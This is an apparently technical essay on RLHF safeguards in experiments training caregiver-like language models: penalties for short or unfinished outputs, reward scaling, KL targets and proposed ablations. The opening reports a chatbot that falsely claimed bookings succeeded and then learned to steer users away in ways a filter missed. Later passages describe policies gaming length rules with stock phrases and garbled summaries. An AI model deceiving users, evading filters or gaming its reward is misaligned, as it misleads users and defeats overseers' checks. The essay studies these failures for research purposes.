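The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. It often helped, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones it let through.

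Human checks work best when they measure something the reward doesn't and their results never enter the reward. For a caregiver model, parents could respond to sentences from several checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each one. If about 15% of responses are requests, roughly 900 responses per checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.7 percentage points. Trained annotators could grade the same sentences for grammar, which would show whether the checkpoints that drew fewer requests also produced more grammatical sentences.

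Reviewers also need to know what to look for, and someone has to act on what they find. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong, but the company gave more weight to the A/B tests. Random samples are a weak safeguard against behaviour aimed at a few users. If 2% of conversations are affected, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of finding no affected ones. Reviewers would do better to read separate samples for different kinds of user, especially the users most likely to reward a harmful answer.

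## How guards against short and unterminated outputs work

A policy rewarded for avoiding replies like "what?" can raise its score without producing better language. It can produce very short outputs, which give a listener little to misunderstand, or run on until it hits the sampling limit, so that the reward model scores an unfinished sentence. Both caregiver experiments used rules against such outputs in every reported run, so some of the gain in grammaticality could come from the rules rather than from caregivers' reactions.

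### Why the failures arise

If caregivers rarely ask for clarification after "oh" or "no", a reward model trained on their replies gives these utterances high scores, and PPO makes them more common. The KL penalty also slightly favors short utterances, because it accumulates over tokens.

Other rewards may not have this problem. Under Liu and colleagues' structural alignment label, a one-word utterance has no pair of neighbouring tags to share with the reply. Their reward for warm replies made utterances longer.

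An output is unterminated when the model reaches the length limit without generating an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. The sampler then cuts it off, which can leave a fragment such as "and then you can put the". If a model has a 10% chance of generating EOS at each step, about 12% of its utterances will run past 20 tokens, compared with about 1% if the chance is 20%.

A mistake in the training code can make unterminated outputs much more common. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, lists the choice of padding token among the details that mattered. Padding tokens are filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length, and many programmers use the end-of-sequence (EOS) token for this. Since training ignores padding, it then ignores the real EOS tokens too, and the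 model often doesn't learn to stop.

In that summarisation system, the reward model produces a score at every token but is trained only on the score at the EOS token. For one summary, the printed scores before the EOS token range from −7.04 to 0.24, but the reward is the final score, 0.65. Without an EOS token, the reward is undefined.

The caregiver reward model has a different weakness in that it may score cut-off text unreliably. It builds on DeBERTa, a type of model that reads a whole text at once, so it returns a number for any string. But it was trained on children's utterances and caregivers' replies, and few of those would break off after exactly 20 tokens. A parent who heard "and then you can put the" might wait for the rest instead of replying.

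### A penalty that goes by the name of rejection sampling

In *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi gave a reward of −1 to any utterance with fewer than three tokens or no EOS token within 20 tokens. Liu and colleagues kept this rule. They call it rejection sampling, as do Fourtassi's lecture slides, but that term normally means discarding unsuitable samples and drawing new ones, which would train the model differently.

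Let p be the share of malformed outputs and r the average score of the others. With the penalty, the average reward is

(1 − p) · r − p

If r is 0.84, each percentage point by which p falls raises the average reward by 0.0184, so PPO strongly pushes the model to make malformed outputs rare. If the researchers discarded malformed outputs instead, the average reward would be r regardless of p, so training would not push the model to stop producing them. At p = 10%, the researchers would also have to draw about 1.11 samples for every usable one.

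The name "rejection sampling" probably goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who used both procedures. When they prepared story continuations for human labelers, they used rejection sampling in the normal sense, drawing samples until one had a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 and ending the text there. During reinforcement learning, they instead gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without such a full stop. Summaries had to contain a line break between tokens 55 and 75. They called the full-stop rule a crude approximation of "end of sentence" and chose it because it was easy to build into training. A later reproduction of their code, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, discusses "rejection sampling" under policy training, which may be how the name spread to the penalty.

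The minimum length excludes some normal speech, because families often use short utterances. "All gone" is a good thing for a toddler to say, and fragments make up nearly half of the utterances in real conversations with children up to three. Whether a short utterance passes can also depend on how tokens are counted. "Thank you." has three tokens if the full stop counts as one and two if it doesn't. The upper limit excludes less normal speech, since few sentences that adults say to small children are longer than 20 words.

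### What −1 means on different scales

A reward of −1 penalizes an output only if ordinary outputs score higher, and the severity of the penalty depends on how much ordinary scores vary. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A malformed output therefore scored one standard deviation below the mean, and about 16% of ordinary outputs scored even lower if the scores were normally distributed.

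Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but they didn't rescale the spread. They suspect that OpenAI's original summarisation code replaced the score with −1 whenever a summary lacked an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which they call the "EOS trick". On their scale, a fixed −1 doesn't guarantee that an unfinished summary scores below a complete one. Their largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to two complete summaries that a small model had written before PPO, so both would have scored higher under the trick if they had been left unfinished. Their final models still learned to end their summaries.

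Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool in the company's TRL library, recommends a missing-EOS penalty that avoids this problem by subtracting a fixed amount from the score instead of replacing it. With a penalty of 1, an unfinished summary that scored −3.4 would get −4.4, so it would always do worse than a finished one with the same original score. But the total still includes the original score, which means little for an unfinished summary. An early draft of Lambert's *RLHF Book* is stricter, saying that a reward model should score a response only if it contains an EOS token.

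In the caregiver experiments, the penalty of −1 is large compared with the difference in reward between grammatical and ungrammatical utterances. Their average rewards are 0.864 and 0.817, a gap of 0.047. The penalty is about 1.84 below the midpoint of these averages, or 39 times the gap. Cutting the share of malformed outputs by one percentage point therefore raises the average reward as much as turning 39% of all utterances from ungrammatical to grammatical.

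### How one malformed output hides the grammatical signal

Early in training, the reward mostly trains the model to finish its sentences. This effect is easy to see when the program normalises advantages by the batch's mean and standard deviation, as Huang and colleagues' does.

Suppose a batch has ten outputs, of which five are grammatical, four are ungrammatical and one is malformed. For simplicity, each output has a single advantage, equal to its score minus the batch mean. The mean score is 0.659 and the standard deviation is 0.553. In the last column, a complete but ungrammatical sentence replaces the malformed output.

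| Output | Score | Normalised, one malformed | Normalised, none malformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 0.864 | +0.37 | +1.00 |
| Ungrammatical | 0.817 | +0.29 | −1.00 |
| Malformed | −1 | −3.00 | – |

One malformed output shrinks the difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from 2.00 to 0.085. It also makes PPO raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences instead of lowering it, because they score so much better than the malformed output.

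The last column overstates the recovery because it assumes that only grammar affects scores. In practice, scores also vary with topic, length and word choice. The next table assumes that these other factors give the scores within each group a standard deviation of 0.05, and that half of the complete sentences are grammatical.

| Share of outputs that are malformed | Grammatical gap after normalising |
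|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 |
| None | 0.85 |

The signal recovers as malformed outputs disappear, which should happen quickly because training pushes against them so strongly. But even a 0.1% share of malformed outputs, about one in each batch of 1,024 that Liu and colleagues used, reduces the gap by about 30%.

In practice, PPO assigns an advantage to each token, which changes these numbers in both directions. An unterminated utterance has 20 tokens and a typical one perhaps six, so unterminated outputs weigh more heavily in the average than their number suggests. But the value function can learn that an utterance with 18 tokens and no ending is likely to fail, so the last tokens have smaller advantages.

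The penalty would dominate even without normalisation, because the gap between the malformed output and a normal one would still be 39 times the gap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Normalisation lets the smaller gap recover by enlarging it once the batch contains no larger one.

Rescaling the reward model first, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would weaken the penalty for malformed outputs. With the spread assumed above, the grammatical gap would become 0.85, and a malformed output at −1 would be only slightly further than 0.85 from the average. This milder penalty might let more malformed outputs through. The other rewards would also grow about 18-fold, so the researchers would have to adjust the KL penalty. It might work better to start with −1 on the present scale and discard malformed outputs once they are rare. The model would first learn to finish its sentences, and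 the few remaining failures would no longer obscure the effect of grammar on the reward.

Rescaling rewards can also affect length by itself. Huang and colleagues tested "reward whitening", which divides the per-token rewards by their standard deviation without shifting their mean. Models trained with it wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, although the difference in win rate largely disappeared among summaries of equal length.

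The formula suggests a reason. Suppose every summary has 30 tokens, with a reward of 4.5 at the end and 0 elsewhere. The mean reward is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.81. Whitening turns each 0 into

(0 − 0.15) / 0.81 + 0.15 ≈ −0.04

so every extra token now costs something. In a caregiver model with six-token sentences and a final reward of 0.85, the same step would turn each 0 into about −0.31, a heavy charge for each additional word. Liu and colleagues don't list reward whitening among their settings. Anyone who adds it to a model with short outputs should check whether the sentences shrink.

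### Random openings

A model can satisfy the length rules by repeating one complete sentence over and over. Four other guards are meant to keep the output varied and close to ordinary speech.

Each training utterance opens with one or two tokens of caregiver speech, such as "the", "can you" or "because", and the model continues from there instead of always starting with its most probable word. The reward therefore applies to many constructions, including some the model would rarely start on its own.

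PPO rewards only the tokens that the model generates, so the model gets no direct feedback on its choice of first word. In the evaluation, however, Liu and colleagues gave the model only a start symbol, so it had to choose the first word itself. Any change in how it begins a sentence must have come from side effects of training, such as changes to weights that different positions share.

This matters for the suspicion that the learner only switched to safer sentences, because it couldn't directly learn to begin with safer words. It could only learn to continue more safely from a beginning it hadn't chosen. If the samples showed that the first words were distributed much as before and grammaticality still rose, the gain would have to come from the continuations.

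The openings have a cost as well. Because they come from adults, they add to the distribution shift.

### The entropy term and the language-modelling loss

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Liu and colleagues add 0.001 times the entropy to the objective that training maximises, to reduce the risk that the model concentrates its probability on one token too early.

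With a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is log 5,000, or about 8.5 nats. The entropy term can therefore contribute at most 0.0085, while normalised advantages are typically around 1. It may affect the choice between two words that earn the same reward, but it can't stop a collapse that the reward strongly reinforces. It also doesn't distinguish useful variety from errors. After "he", it rewards "a", as in the ungrammatical "he a lion", as much as "was".

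Alongside each PPO update, the language-modelling loss continues the model's original training in next-word prediction at a low weight, presumably on caregivers' speech. Liu and colleagues include it to counter language drift, a model's tendency to move away from natural language during reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning cut the probability of a caregiver's next word from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss for that word would rise by 2.3, and with a weight of 0.001 this would add 0.0023 to the total loss.

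The KL penalty applies only to sentences the policy produces, and it penalizes those that were unlikely under the starting model. The language-modelling loss penalizes the policy for assigning low probability to sentences that people said. If the policy stopped asking questions, there would be none for the KL penalty to compare, but the language-modelling loss would still penalize the policy on every question in the caregivers' speech.

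This makes the experiment less clean, because the fine-tuned model gets extra training on input that both models are supposed to share equally. The effect is probably small, since the weight is tiny and the researchers had already stopped pretraining when the error on held-out text no longer improved.

### The KL target

Nikolaus and Fourtassi set a KL target of 2 nats, and Liu and colleagues raised it to 6. The difference is larger than it sounds. Suppose that after a given opening, the policy always uses the same completion, and the starting model used that completion with probability q. The KL divergence for this opening is

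log(1 / q)

A budget of 2 nats allows this only if the starting model already chose the completion at least 14% of the time. With 6 nats, 0.25% is enough. The completion "don't know" could easily be that common after "i" in speech to children, so the higher target permits a stock answer to nearly every opening.

A low target could hold back real learning, but 2 nats probably doesn't, since dropping every ungrammatical sentence might require only about 0.5 nats. Grammaticality also improved in the first experiment, which used the tighter target. Running the same reward at both targets would show whether the looser one leads to better grammar or to more formulas.

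### Newer rules for overlong outputs

Unterminated outputs became a bigger concern when developers began to train models on long chains of reasoning, where a single answer can run to thousands of tokens. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives settings for DAPO, a 2025 method related to GRPO. These settings allow up to 20,480 tokens per answer and drop the KL penalty, so training relies more on the rules about length.

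One of these rules, overlong filtering, leaves truncated answers out of the training loss, which is close to rejection sampling in the original sense. It suits long reasoning because the reasoning in an answer that hits the limit may have been sound up to that point, and a low score would discourage the sound steps along with the excess length. But as the calculation above shows, leaving such answers out does not train the model to finish sooner.

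A second rule, the soft overlong punishment, supplies that reason. It replaces the sudden drop at the limit with a slope. For an output of length n, a limit L and a window C before the limit, the penalty is

0 if n ≤ L − C

(L − C − n) / C if L − C < n ≤ L

−1 if n > L

In the caregiver setting, with L = 20 and C = 5, an utterance of 15 tokens would lose nothing, one of 17 would lose 0.4 and one of 19 would lose 0.8. The score would start to fall before the utterance reached the limit, whereas under the present rule a sentence gets its full score if it ends in time and −1 if it doesn't. But the slope would also lower the score of a good sentence that happens to have 18 tokens.

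The TRL documentation also describes a reward that follows a cosine curve as the answer gets longer. Shorter correct answers get a higher reward, and longer wrong answers get a smaller penalty so that the model keeps exploring when it hasn't found the solution. For example, suppose the reward ranges from 0.5 to 1 for correct answers and from −1 to −0.5 for wrong ones, with a limit of 100 tokens. A correct answer gets 0.93 at 25 tokens and 0.57 at 75, while a wrong answer gets −0.93 at 25 tokens and −0.57 at 75.

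This method can't be applied to caregivers' feedback because it requires labels showing which answers are correct, and the archive has none. If researchers treated a high predicted reward as "correct", the bonus for brevity would push the learner towards the very short utterances that the three-token minimum is meant to prevent.

### What passes every rule

"I don't know." is common in ordinary speech, and it passes the length rules because it is long enough and ends properly. The other guards do little to prevent it. The entropy term has little effect at its present weight, and the KL penalty is small because the starting model often produced the sentence. The language-modelling loss even makes it more likely, because caregivers say it too.

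Random openings prevent the model from using the same stock phrase every time, but it can still learn a separate one for each opening. Consistent with this, the stock phrases among the samples that Liu and colleagues print for clarification requests all begin differently.

A check for an EOS token can't detect missing spaces, because a summary can end properly and still be unreadable. In two runs with a larger model, of 1 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues got summaries such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The policies had moved about 50 and 85 nats from the starting model, yet their total reward was higher than in the other runs, even after the KL penalty. GPT-3.5 judged their summaries better than the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

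These rules all check the form of an output, so they miss sentences that are well formed but empty. Lowering the reward for any sentence that appears many times in the same batch would take little compute. It would penalize "i don't know", but also "what is that?", which real caregivers say often. The model could also avoid the penalty with small variations such as "i don't know that." A reward model given the preceding conversation would address the problem more directly, because it could learn which questions "i don't know" fails to answer.

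### How much of the gain the guards could explain

Guards could raise measured grammaticality even if the caregiver responses had no effect. Suppose 5% of the baseline model's outputs break off at the length limit and the grader marks them all as ungrammatical, while 60% of its complete sentences are grammatical. Its overall grammaticality rate is then 57%. A fine-tuned model that always finishes would score 60%, even if its complete sentences were no better.

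Three points is a large share of the 5.0- and 3.1-point gains that Liu and colleagues found for clarification requests. Their statistical control for length should remove part of such an effect, since unfinished outputs are also the longest. They don't report how many baseline outputs were unfinished, so the effect's true contribution could be close to zero.

All the rewards were used with the same guards, so the 14-point difference between clarification requests (+5.0) and semantic contingency (−9.2) must come from the rewards, or from how the rewards interact with the guards. But the comparison doesn't show how much each reward changed the model's score by itself. If the guards alone raised the score by 3 points, clarification requests would have raised it by 2 and semantic contingency would have lowered it by 12. The 1.7-point gain for acknowledgments might then not come from the reward.

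To separate the effect of the guards from the effect of the information in the reward, researchers could keep every guard and remove only that information. In each batch, they would shuffle the reward model's scores at random among the well-formed utterances and leave malformed ones at −1. The scores would keep the same average and spread but would no longer depend on what the model had said. This is better than giving every well-formed utterance the same score, because the spread would then soon fall close to zero, and normalisation, which divides by the spread, would magnify any small differences that remained.

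A second run would keep the real scores and switch the guards off. The grammaticality rates here are invented to show how to read the results:

| Run | Scores | Guards | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | None | 60% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | On | 62% |
| Full method | Real | On | 65% |
| No guards | Real | Off | 50% |

In this example, feedback accounts for 3 of the 5 points and the guards for 2. The last row would show that the method doesn't work without guards, but not that the guards cause the gain. The guards might only stop the model from collapsing before it learns from the feedback.

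The comparison should also match sentences by length. Huang and colleagues matched their summaries this way because PPO had made them longer and the judge tended to favour longer ones. Their PPO models still beat the starting models at every length, which is much stronger evidence than the overall win rate.

Further runs could switch off one guard at a time. The −1 rule and the random openings are the most interesting to test, because the entropy term and the language-modelling loss have such small weights that removing them may change little. With nine runs per condition at about six hours each, each row of the table would take about 54 hours on a single graphics processor for each amount of pretraining. The shuffled run should come first, because it is needed to tell how much of the 5.0 points comes from what caregivers said.
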